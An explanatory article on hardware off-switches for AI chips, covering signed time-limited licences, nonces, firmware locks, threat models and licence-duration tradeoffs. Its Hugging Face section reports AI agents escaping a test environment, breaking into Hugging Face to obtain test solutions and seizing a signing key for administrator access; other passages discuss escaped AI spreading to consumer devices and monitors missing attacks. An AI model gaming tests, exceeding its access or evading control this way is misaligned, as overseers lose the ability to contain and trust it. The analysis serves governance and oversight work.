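# Hardware off-switches for AI chips: signed, time-limited authorisation and shutdown at the level of computing power

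## AI chips as a point of control, and what an off-switch is

A hardware off-switch for AI is a lock in a computer chip that lets the chip work only while it holds a recent, cryptographically signed permission from an outside authority. The permission covers a limited time or number of operations, and the chip stops if no new permission arrives before the old one runs out. The idea is part of compute governance, the effort to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring computing power ("compute"). Researchers have published designs and cost estimates for such locks, but no chipmaker is publicly known to sell an AI chip with one built in for this purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and put off-switches under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

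### What the chips do

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built specifically to multiply and add large tables of numbers, doing very many of these operations at once. Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist largely of such tables. The numbers in the tables, called weights, start out random. During training, computers run examples through the network, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, adjust all the weights slightly, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. Using the finished model, called inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic, but the weights stay fixed.

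Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, so a single H100 at full speed would need about ten years. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates that training within a year would take 82 such chips for PaLM, a Google model of 2022, and about 412,000 for a projected model with ten trillion weights. These figures are minimums, since no real training run keeps every chip fully busy. Training also requires many chips because the weights of a large model do not fit into one chip's memory. Engineers split the weights across many chips and connect them with very fast links so that all the weights can be updated in step.

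AI data centres are large because they hold so many chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It also reports that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years. One copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips to run, but serving a popular model to the public takes thousands.

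### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Trained models and the code used to train them are files, which anyone who has them can easily copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. By contrast, a chip that one person is using is unavailable to others, and its owner can keep everyone else away from it. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their performance. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need power lines, cooling plant and building permits, although an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial site.

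Few companies can make AI chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These figures date from 2020 to 2023 and the shares can change, but a rule about how chips are built would still have to apply to only a handful of firms.

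Control over chips gives the most leverage over training the largest models and over mass deployment. It gives little over small models or over stolen or published copies of a large model, which Shavit notes can run undetected on consumer hardware. Better algorithms weaken this leverage by reducing the number of chips a given capability requires. Training may also spread out. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, which makes looking for large data centres a less reliable way to find training than it was.

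Whoever physically has a chip can keep others from using it, a further gap that the off-switch is meant to fill. A government can refuse an export licence, its legal permission to ship a controlled product abroad, but the refusal doesn't stop a chip from working once it has crossed the border. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the smuggling of AI chips to China as already under way and likely to grow. An off-switch depends on an operating licence, a signed message that, unlike an export licence, acts on the chip itself, wherever the chip is and whoever owns it.

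### Four things that go by the name "kill switch"

Journalists and politicians use "kill switch" for at least four arrangements, and only one of them is an off-switch in the sense defined above.

The obvious way for a willing operator to stop an AI system is to cut the power to the data centre or halt its servers, which requires no change to the chips. This is no use against an operator who doesn't want to stop. Even a willing operator may have trouble finding everything that has to be shut down because, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out, strong AI systems run across many machines and there is no single plug to pull. The same article uses the term "kill switch" more broadly to include software, such as a Salesforce product that lets a company block the credentials its AI agents use.

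A public authority can order a developer to shut down a model. Such an order binds people and companies, so it works when the developer or the firm hosting the model obeys. It does not affect copies of the weights that others hold. Legislators have also used the popular phrase "kill switch" in the title of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Most people probably imagine an off-switch as a command sent remotely to shut down a chip. This design alarms customers. On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. It has argued publicly that built-in kill switches create single points of failure that adversaries could exploit, and that features such as remote wiping on a phone are no precedent, because the user controls them. A remote command also works only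 if it reaches the chip, so a smuggler could defeat it by unplugging a cable. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection.

The hardware off-switch reverses the default, so the chip stops unless it receives a fresh permission. It is a dead man's switch, like the pedal in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off. A smuggler who cuts the cable therefore loses the use of the chip, but so does a lawful owner whose permission fails to arrive. Nvidia's objection about single points of failure applies to this design at least as much as to a remote command, since whoever can withhold permissions can stop every chip that depends on them.

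Specialists classify these mechanisms differently. Ansari lists "hardware-embedded off-switches" and "remote performance degradation and disablement" as separate mechanisms, although in both descriptions the chip fails if nobody renews its licence.

Location verification is a separate mechanism that often comes up in the same debates. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An enforcement agency can use this to decide where to look, but the check leaves the chip running. The two mechanisms could be combined by withholding authorisation from any chip that fails the location check, but either can be used without the other. The distinction matters politically. *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund's defence of a US bill on location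 checks that the group supports, says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

### Signatures, nonces and firmware

For a dead man's switch to work, the chip must accept real, new permissions and reject fake or old ones, even in the hands of an owner who may want to use them. Two standard cryptographic tools make this possible.

The first is the digital signature. The authoriser, the party that issues permissions, signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret. Every chip holds the matching public key, which anyone may know because it can check signatures but not produce them. A example with small numbers shows how this works in RSA, the method that the US government failed to contain. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 5, the authoriser raises it to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder,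 14, is the signature. The chip cubes 14 to get 2,744 and divides by 33. It accepts the signature because the remainder is 5, the number that was signed.

The second tool is a nonce, a number used once, which is the 5 in this example. The chip picked it at random and sent it with its request. Suppose the owner records the answer, 14, and replays it the next day, hoping to run the chip for ever on one permission. By then the chip has picked a new nonce, say 8, so it rejects the old answer, which still yields 5. Only the authoriser can work out the right reply, 2, which gives 8 when cubed.

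With keys this small, anyone could find the 7, because it follows from 33 being 3 times 11. Working RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which nobody knows how to split into factors in any practical time on existing computers. A real system also signs a condensed fingerprint of the entire message, so an owner cannot change "one day" to "ten years" without invalidating the signature. Petrie's design uses a more compact method than RSA and nonces of 128 binary digits, which make a repeat extremely unlikely.

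The chip holds no secret that would help someone forge an authorisation. Someone who takes it apart and reads every circuit learns the public key, which was never hidden. They can still attack the part of the chip that checks authorisations, and most of the argument about whether off-switches can be trusted concerns that part.

The check can sit in a dedicated circuit or in firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Manufacturers already protect firmware with signatures. At startup, the chip checks the firmware's signature against a public key fixed in the hardware and runs only firmware that passes. CNAS (2024) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, which allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run and so helps deter theft. Nvidia has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards,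 which Shavit cites as a precedent for putting rules into a chip's firmware. Because the manufacturer also signed older versions, an owner could reinstall one that lacks the new rule unless the chip blocks any return to earlier versions.

### From monitoring to licences

Shavit's March 2023 paper proposes a way for a government, or a foreign rival, to verify after the fact that nobody has used large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. Firmware on each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments and record a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data will match. The developer would keep a transcript of the training process, and inspectors would check whether the training it describes would produce the weights the chip recorded. A directory of chip owners, built by tracking chips from the factory onwards, would prevent anyone from hiding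 a stock of chips.

Inspectors do not need to check every chip. A training run the size of GPT-3, completed in a month, would occupy about 120 H100s. If the owner has 1,000 chips, roughly one in eight would hold evidence of the run, and inspecting about 20 a month would give a 90% chance of finding some. Larger runs are easier to detect. Shavit estimates that detecting a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere among ten million chips worldwide would take about 232 full-time inspectors, compared with the 280 employed by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Shavit acknowledges that the method for verifying transcripts was unfinished. The scheme also only partly covered the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, because many lacked the necessary security features.

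This is monitoring, so a chip that broke the rules would keep working. In one variant, though, the chip signs each fingerprint, sends it to a central server, and must wait for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming. This would become an off-switch if the outside party running the server could decide to withhold the acknowledgement.

In January 2024, a CNAS report proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, it held a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence key periodically, much as a software firm renews a product key, and could let the licence lapse if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export controls or refused a legally required verification. The report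 recommended introducing the system in stages. Early licences would be delivered as firmware updates to exported chips. Later chips would show visible traces of tampering, so that occasional inspections would suffice, and eventually chips would resist tampering outright. The report estimated that the technical work would take the leading firms 18 months to four years.

A month later, Sastry and eighteen colleagues from universities, research institutes and OpenAI published a paper that describes, among many other policy options, a co-processor on the chip that holds a signed digital certificate. A regulator would periodically renew the authorisation, and the chip's producer would administer it. If the certificate expired or was illegitimate, the chip would stop or slow down. Newspapers picked up this passage, and The Register, a technology news site, quoted it at length in an account that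 Slashdot passed on under the headline *Scientists Propose AI Apocalypse Kill Switches*. The paper is much more guarded than that headline suggests. Sastry and colleagues call this class of measures "highly speculative" and their robustness unproven, and they warn that criminals, or an AI system out of control, might turn the disabling mechanism against the infrastructure it sits in. They would consider such measures only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

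The two documents are closer than they sound. CNAS stresses that commercial chips already have much of the required functionality, and they do have signed firmware and the ability to prove to a remote party what software they are running. But its report also accepts that commercial versions do not typically withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, which is the kind of attacker an off-switch has to resist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, from May 2025, repeats the proposal for chips that operate only with a licence and still lists tamper resistance as an open challenge. More detailed designs try to close this gap in different ways. RAND's "offline licensing" and a firmware lock by Petrie build on security features that chips already have, while Petrie's later scheme would put thousands of small locks into the silicon of chips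 that nobody has made yet.

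## Whom and what an off-switch is meant to stop

The case for an off-switch depends on the opponent. A switch that stops smugglers may fail against a government with its own chip laboratories, and one that stops both may do nothing about an AI system that misbehaves on chips its owner is entitled to run. Five opponents come up in the literature: people who smuggle or steal chips, a covert private project, a state that openly seizes chips, a developer that defies an order or an agreement, and an AI system outside its operator's control.

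### Why act on the chips and not on the model

Deleting a model's weights, closing its users' accounts or halting its program affects only one copy of the model, and only if whoever holds that copy is willing to act. Any other copies still need chips to run on, and a chip whose licence has expired will not run them, regardless of who trained the model or what the chip's owner wants.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also treats computing power as the main point of intervention for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work. It distinguishes the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference and post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model. A limit on training comes too late if a dangerous model already exists. An off-switch stops all of these activities at once, which also makes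 it blunt. Petrie proposes a licence that covers the whole chip, whatever it is computing, and leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work.

The argument fails wherever chips lack the lock, because the weights can be moved to those chips. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity would stay outside any hardware regime for a substantial transition period, even if every new chip had to comply. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the lock would stop being effective against use much sooner than against training.

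### Smuggled and stolen chips

The lock works best against theft. The rightful owner reports the loss, the authoriser stops issuing licences for those chips, and the thief is left with hardware that won't run. In Petrie's design, each licence tops up a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs a chip to carry it away loses any hours left on it.

Smuggling is harder to stop, because the registered buyer may be part of the scheme. In Petrie's design, the chip's nonces would probably reach the authoriser through the chip's owner. A front company could collect nonces from chips in a forbidden country, present them as coming from its declared data centre, and send the licences back. The signature on a licence proves who issued it, not where the chip is. The authoriser therefore needs other evidence, such as a location check or an inspection, to know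 which chips to refuse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to build in a location check, so that a chip will not operate unless it can verify that it is close to trusted landmarks.

Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to inspecting data centres periodically. These simpler measures can reveal that chips are missing, but someone then has to recover them, possibly from a country that won't help. The lock makes recovery less urgent. It may also deter diversion, because a chip that will lose its approval signal isn't worth diverting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses this benefit, but the deterrent works only if smugglers expect the authoriser to discover the diversion.

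### A covert private project

Petrie designed the lock mainly to stop a well-funded non-government group, such as a project with $1 billion and serious hardware expertise that wants to secretly unlock 10,000 or more chips. At full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^19 operations a second, enough to repeat the training of GPT-3 in under nine hours or complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 12 days. Real runs would take longer, and the same work would take years on a handful of unlocked chips.

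The lock can therefore still work against this opponent if some chips are unlocked, as long as unlocking stays slow, expensive and specific to each chip. A budget of $1 billion for 10,000 chips is $100,000 a chip, which also has to cover the chip itself, the building, the power and the staff. This calculation no longer holds if one method unlocks every chip, or if the project steals the authoriser's signing key.

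An off-switch also does not protect against a group using a stolen model, because a patient group might unlock, one at a time, the few dozen chips that one copy needs. To address this danger, the FlexHEG proposal would let a developer authorise a model to run only on particular devices, from which nobody could extract the weights. Barnett and colleagues give models that run only on specific hardware their lowest readiness grade, which is for ideas without a functional prototype.

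A project of 10,000 chips is hard to hide. It would draw more than 12 megawatts before cooling, based on the cluster that Sastry and colleagues cite, and once investigators find the site, the police can shut it down. The lock is a backup in case the search fails or takes too long.

### A state that openly seizes chips

In what Petrie calls the "ambitious" threat model, a government takes over chips on its territory and has its engineers work on unlocking them, with no need for secrecy. It may have helped design or make the chips, it may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, and it probably has laboratories with the right tools. Location checks are pointless here because the chips' location is already known.

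The lock can at most delay a state that seizes the chips. If soldiers take over a running data centre, the chips work until their allowance runs out, which takes at most a day with one-day licences. The state's engineers then have to defeat the locks, and other governments can negotiate or impose sanctions while they try. Nobody has measured how long this would take, because nobody has built such a chip. The delay helps little if the state holds a signing key or already has enough unlocked chips.

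The obvious alternative is to keep the chips out of places where they could be seized. Petrie accepts that direct physical control of data centres is the most straightforward way to govern them, and proposes the lock because economic pressure and strategic interests put chips in places with little oversight. But if the lock reassures exporters enough that they ship more chips abroad, a successful seizure will yield more chips.

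### A developer that defies an order or an agreement

A government doesn't need a hardware off-switch to stop a developer that obeys orders. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, relies on such orders. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports that companies with powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and that the secretary of Homeland Security could order the companies to use it. Fines for violating an emergency order would reach $20 million a day.

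If the developer ignores the fines, the authorities can cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how outsiders could confirm that a data centre is off by measuring the power it draws, finding out what backup generation it has on site, and perhaps using thermal imaging. An operator could also unplug only the AI chips while cameras or inspectors watch. Cutting the power to a whole site shuts down any other important computing in the building, so the paper advises against housing such computing with AI chips.

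So an off-switch adds little in a country whose police can reach the site, except against chips that the firm has hidden. It adds more when the chips are abroad, or when two governments have agreed to limits and neither trusts the other to raid its own leading company. If several parties had to approve each licence, as Petrie suggests they could, any of them might respond to a breach by withholding approval, without sending anyone across a border. But a developer backed by its government has the resources of a state, so the lock would have to withstand the same engineers as in an open seizure.

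A developer acting alone is a weaker opponent. Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts attackers into three tiers, with commercial actors in the first. These firms want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties, and they mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks rather than cutting into silicon. Existing techniques can in principle stop them.

### An AI system outside its operator's control

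An off-switch may also be meant to stop an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, even when the chips' owner is honest and the licence is valid. Ma and Forzani (2026) point out in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that most earlier hardware proposals guard against people who should not have the chip. An AI agent is closer to an insider. It needs broad access to be useful, and it runs in the same software as the rules that restrain it, so it may be able to change them. Ma and Forzani want enforcement to sit below any layer the model can reach. A lock in the silicon meets that condition, unlike a shutdown command in ordinary software.

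Ordinary licensing would still keep such a system running. The data centre's software would request licences automatically, and the authoriser would approve them because the customer was in good standing. Somebody has to notice the trouble and tell the authoriser to refuse. Ma and Forzani treat detection as a separate research problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also leaves detection out of its framework for responding to such emergencies.

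That framework starts from the infrastructure an AI system needs to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Gruetzemacher argues that refusing licences would do the most good in a short window just after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet set up copies elsewhere. Later, the system might have spread to consumer devices, which the authorities cannot easily control, or left dormant copies there that restart once the emergency measures end. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model scattered over such devices would run with excessive delays, so spreading this way would help it survive more than operate at full strength. Barnett and colleagues likewise consider shutdown relatively straightforward for an AI system confined to data centres, but doubt that it is feasible for one that has spread widely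 across personal computers, and warn that tracking such a system down might be effectively impossible.

Officials may not know that they are dealing with an AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a huge cyberattack. At first nobody could say who was behind it, and participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in game time, they learned that AI agents were responsible. They then asked for a plan to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down, which they thought the United States did not have. A role-play can show what officials would ask for but not whether it would work. Even so, an off-switch would provide only the shutdown, and officials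 would still need a way to identify and track the compromised systems.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, but waiting a day for a licence to expire is not rapid. Stopping everything can also do harm. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the idea that people can simply switch AI off assumes that interrupting it won't create an even greater hazard, which may be false once AI supports essential services.

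### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's first statement (2026), agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain solutions to the test.

The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the internal alert that set off OpenAI's own response came on 19 July, and the first evidence that its agents might be responsible came on 20 July.

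Suppose that every chip running these models had carried a perfect lock with a one-day licence. The last possible moment of operation would then be:

*latest stop = time of refusal + time left on the licence*

If the authoriser had refused to renew the chips' one-day licences on 20 July, the chips would have stopped by 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. Even an instant switch would have stopped them a week too late. The authoriser would have renewed the licences on 11, 12 and 13 July because it had no reason to refuse. Hour-long licences would have stopped the chips at most 23 hours sooner, while noticing the problem ten days earlier could have prevented the break-in.

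Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July would not have helped an authoriser much. Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent, but nobody yet knew whose it was, so the authoriser would have had to either wait or stop every developer's chips.

A daily licence would have given the authoriser earlier chances to stop the chips. OpenAI's timeline shows agents using an internal server to reach outside computers on 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion began, so the licence would have come up for renewal about 46 times in between. On 5 July staff noticed unusual activity on the server, opened a security incident and rebuilt the server. OpenAI could have halted the tests itself. The authoriser could also have stopped the chips that day, five days before the intrusion, by refusing to renew the licence, but it would have needed to know about the problem and be willing to halt a company's research because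 of it.

The lock might have done more after 20 July. OpenAI stopped those tests soon after it began to investigate, but it did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main family of models, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. A refusal covering the whole research cluster would have stopped that version by 21 July, even if nobody knew it existed, but it would also have stopped all the other research on those chips. There is little independent evidence on this phase because OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

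OpenAI claims that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a one-day licence not renewed after the alert would have expired just in time. But OpenAI's new rules require staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so a willing operator would stop the agents sooner than an expiring licence would.

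The claim is also OpenAI's own, made in hindsight, and monitors of this kind miss a lot. In a test of Anthropic's monitoring that Axios describes, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. People familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company runs so many tests at once that employees sometimes struggle to monitor the data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

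A licence could help with detection if the authoriser required a review of the agents' recent activity before each renewal, although the review might still miss what the company's own staff missed. The authoriser would also have to keep its signing keys well away from the models, because in this incident agents obtained a signing key for an internal server and used it to make themselves administrators.

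The table sets what the lock adds against each opponent beside its conditions and the simpler alternatives.

| Threat | What the off-switch adds | What it depends on | Simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or smuggled chips | Makes the chips useless wherever they end up, and so less worth taking | The authoriser learns which chips are missing | Shipment tracking, inspections and location checks, which find chips but do not stop them |
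| Covert private project (about $1 billion, 10,000 or more chips) | Makes large-scale training slow and costly, but does less against a few dozen chips running a stolen model | No single trick or stolen key opens every chip | Looking for the power supply and raiding the site |
| State that openly seizes chips | Delay of unknown length | The state has no signing key and too few unlocked chips of its own | Keeping the chips out of its territory |
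| Developer that defies an order or agreement | Little at home; more when the chips are abroad or governments distrust each other | The developer's government does not help it break the locks | Legal orders and fines, then cutting the power |
| AI system outside its operator's control | A stop that software cannot override, covering copies nobody has listed | Someone notices in time, and the system has not spread to unlocked chips | The operator halts its own servers, which is faster if it still controls them |

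## How a signed, time-limited licence works

The licence in the Hugging Face example lasts one day, but its duration and other parts of the mechanism can be adjusted. CNAS notes that some commercial products already depend on hardware licences. Ansari's example is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who hold a licence. A lock on AI chips must withstand attempts by owners who have far more to gain from breaking it. The cycle below follows Petrie's design for a lock in the silicon, which Ansari considers the most detailed so far.

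### One cycle, step by step

1. A security block, a small circuit on the chip, generates a nonce of 128 binary digits and outputs it.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, over the internet or by any other route.
3. The authoriser decides whether the chip may keep running. If so, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The owner loads the licence into the chip. The security block checks the signature against its public key and compares the nonce in the licence with the one it generated.
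5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance and discards the nonce, so that nobody can load the same licence twice.
6. Each time the block performs the operation it controls, it subtracts one unit from the allowance.
7. At zero, the block stops performing that operation, and the chip can no longer compute correctly until a new licence arrives.

A lawful owner would automate the exchange and renew long before the allowance ran out. The decision in step 3 could be automatic for chips the authoriser has already approved, or it could depend on what the owner has been doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests renewing a licence only if auditors have received evidence that the chips were used within agreed rules.

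The owner carries the messages in both directions but has few ways to cheat. An altered licence fails the signature check, and a licence copied to another chip contains the wrong nonce. An owner who withholds a licence stops only their own chip. Petrie therefore treats everything outside the security block as untrusted, including the part of the chip that collects the nonces and hands out the licences.

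A licence runs out even on a chip that the authoriser has lost track of. An "off" command would need much more reliable delivery than a licence does, because the owner could block it.

### Keeping an old licence from working again

An old licence is useless only if its nonce never comes up again. Petrie's main design relies on chance to avoid repeats. Each block contains a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth with tiny random variations in timing, and the block turns these variations into random bits. One such generator needs only about 70 transistors. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values.

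To estimate the risk of a repeat, Petrie imagines a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each. Every block receives two licences a day for five years:

*10^6 chips × 10^3 blocks × 2 licences a day × 365 days × 5 years = 3.65 × 10^12 licences*

The paper gives the total as 36 × 10^12, which is about ten times too high for these factors but would fit the 10,000 blocks per chip that the paper uses elsewhere. Dividing the corrected total by 3.4 × 10^38 gives a chance of about 10^-26 that a new nonce matches any earlier one, rather than the paper's 10^-25. The conclusion holds with either figure. If an owner had collected every licence ever issued and could make a block generate a billion new nonces a second for five years, the chance of at least one match would be about two in a billion. A match would unlock one block for one licence period.

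All this assumes that the random generator works. If an attacker could force all but 20 of the 128 binary digits to fixed values, only about a million nonces would be possible. After five years of two licences a day, the owner would have 3,650 old licences for that block, and a few hundred restarts would probably produce a nonce that matched one of them. Petrie proposes combining digits from several generators, so that the result is unpredictable as long as at least one generator is. Because it is hard to verify that a random generator is sound, Petrie also proposes blocks that don't use one.

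Those blocks build the nonce from a permanent block number and a count of the licences used. The count must survive power loss, and the owner must not be able to lower it. Petrie would store it in antifuses, which are memory cells that the chip can write once and never erase. Each licence would use up one cell. Daily licences for five years take 1,825 cells, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000. Hourly licences would take 43,800. Extra restarts also use up cells, because a chip needs a new licence each time it powers on.

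Writing to an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the security block, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable that supply. The count would then stay the same, so the nonce would repeat and the old licence would work again. To prevent this, the block would have to confirm that it had written the new count before raising the allowance.

Existing chips have less room for such a count. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version in which the authoriser numbers the licences. Each licence names one chip, and that chip accepts only licences numbered higher than any it has already used. The last number is hard to store securely. If it were kept in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory, use a licence, and then restore the copy so that the licence looked unused. Signing the record wouldn't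 help, because the old copy has a valid signature too. *Storing data that is updated regularly on a client machine securely* (Los, 2021) discusses the same problem in pay-per-use software that runs offline. It offers a way to make tampering harder and help vendors detect it, which falls short of preventing it.

Petrie's firmware version would use the write-once memory that already stops the chip from going back to old firmware, but perhaps only tens or hundreds of its bits are free. If each licence used one bit and 100 bits were free, a chip meant to last five years could take a new licence only about every 18 days. If a chip has no secure memory to spare, Petrie would have it send the authoriser a new random request each time it starts, much as in the silicon design.

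The choice between random and counter-based nonces also affects who can predict them. Random nonces look like encrypted data, so a company that keeps its data centre off the internet for secrecy may worry that someone could use them to smuggle information out. Petrie acknowledges this concern and puts the output at roughly 10 kilobytes. A guard could check a counter-based nonce, because anyone who knows the block number and the count can work out what it should be. But the owner could also work out future nonces and request next month's licences today, so the authoriser would have to keep its own count and refuse to sign licences early.

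### What the allowance counts

A "one-day licence" could mean a day on the calendar, a day's worth of a chip's operations, or the amount of arithmetic a chip can do in a day. Each type requires different hardware support and expires at a different time.

A calendar date is the easiest limit to write into law, but the chip then needs a clock that keeps running when the power is off and that the owner can't set back. Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for a processor that enforces time-based rules. Nvidia already faces a similar problem with the software it licenses for dividing one chip among several virtual machines. To stop customers from winding their clocks back, its system refuses a licence if the customer's clock and the licence server's differ by more than 10 minutes. According to Nvidia's documentation, a common cause of this error is a clock that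 wasn't adjusted for daylight saving time.

A licence that expires 86,400 seconds after it is loaded needs only a timer that runs while the chip has power. The owner might try to make the licence last longer by slowing the timer. But if the timer and the chip's arithmetic depend on the same clock signal, this also slows the arithmetic, so the chip does no more work in total before the licence expires.

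Petrie's firmware version limits each licence by counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Every AI chip can count these cycles, and the count tracks how long the chip is in use. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eleven and a half days at a billion cycles a second.

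In the silicon design, each security block counts the operations that it performs itself. For a circuit that acts a billion times a second, a day's allowance is:

*10^9 operations a second × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^13 units*

Storing this number takes a counter with 47 binary digits, which goes up to about 1.41 × 10^14. A counter with 46 digits stops at about 7.04 × 10^13. An hour's allowance needs 42 digits and a 30-day month's needs 52. Moving from hourly to monthly licences therefore adds only ten digits, so the counter hardly limits how long a licence can last.

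An allowance measured in operations limits how much work a chip can do but sets no deadline. If the circuit is busy only a tenth of the time, a "one-day" allowance lasts ten days. This hardly matters when the aim is to stop a large training run, because the chip can't do more than a day's work however long it takes. It matters more when officials want to stop an AI agent that uses its chips lightly. Counting clock cycles works better for that purpose because the count keeps rising while the chip waits for work, as long as its clock is running.

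Total computation is measured by counting arithmetic operations, and some laws use this measure. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari describes a RAND design that would build on the H100's existing performance counters, which record arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, among other things. New logic would compare the count with a licensed maximum, and a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its performance. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest option but also the weakest against a determined owner, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

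No single counter shows the size of a training run spread over thousands of chips, so somebody has to add up the counts without counting the same work twice. That effort makes sense for enforcing a limit on training, but an off-switch only has to control whether a chip runs at all, and counting cycles or simple operations is enough for that. Ansari grades all on-chip metering as "requires R&D".

Any meter also needs protection from an owner who tampers with its wiring. Petrie's firmware paper suggests comparing several readings, and Petrie and Aarne note that power use is hard to fake without physically changing the hardware. If the readings disagree, there must be a penalty, such as losing the remaining allowance, though this would also penalise an honest owner with a faulty sensor.

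### Fast shutdown against tolerance of outages

A chip receives no licence if the issuer refuses one or if the network fails. Any allowance that keeps an honest owner's chips running through a network failure will therefore also keep a dishonest owner's chips running after a refusal.

Suppose that each licence fills the allowance to *T* hours of full-speed operation and that the owner renews every *r* hours. Whenever the licences stop coming, the chip has somewhere between *T* − *r* and *T* hours left. This gives two limits:

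*longest run after a refusal = T*

*outage that every chip survives = T − r*

Renewing more often improves the second figure without worsening the first, but the second can never exceed *T*. The table assumes that owners renew halfway through each licence, so one-day licences need two renewals a day, as in Petrie's estimate. It also assumes a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, and every block needs its own signature. The figures for work after refusal are for 10,000 H100s running at full speed.

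| Licence | Longest run after refusal | Outage every chip survives | Work possible after refusal | Signatures needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3.6 × 10^22 operations, about a ninth of GPT-3's training | About 556,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 8.6 × 10^23 operations, nearly three times GPT-3's training | About 23,000 |
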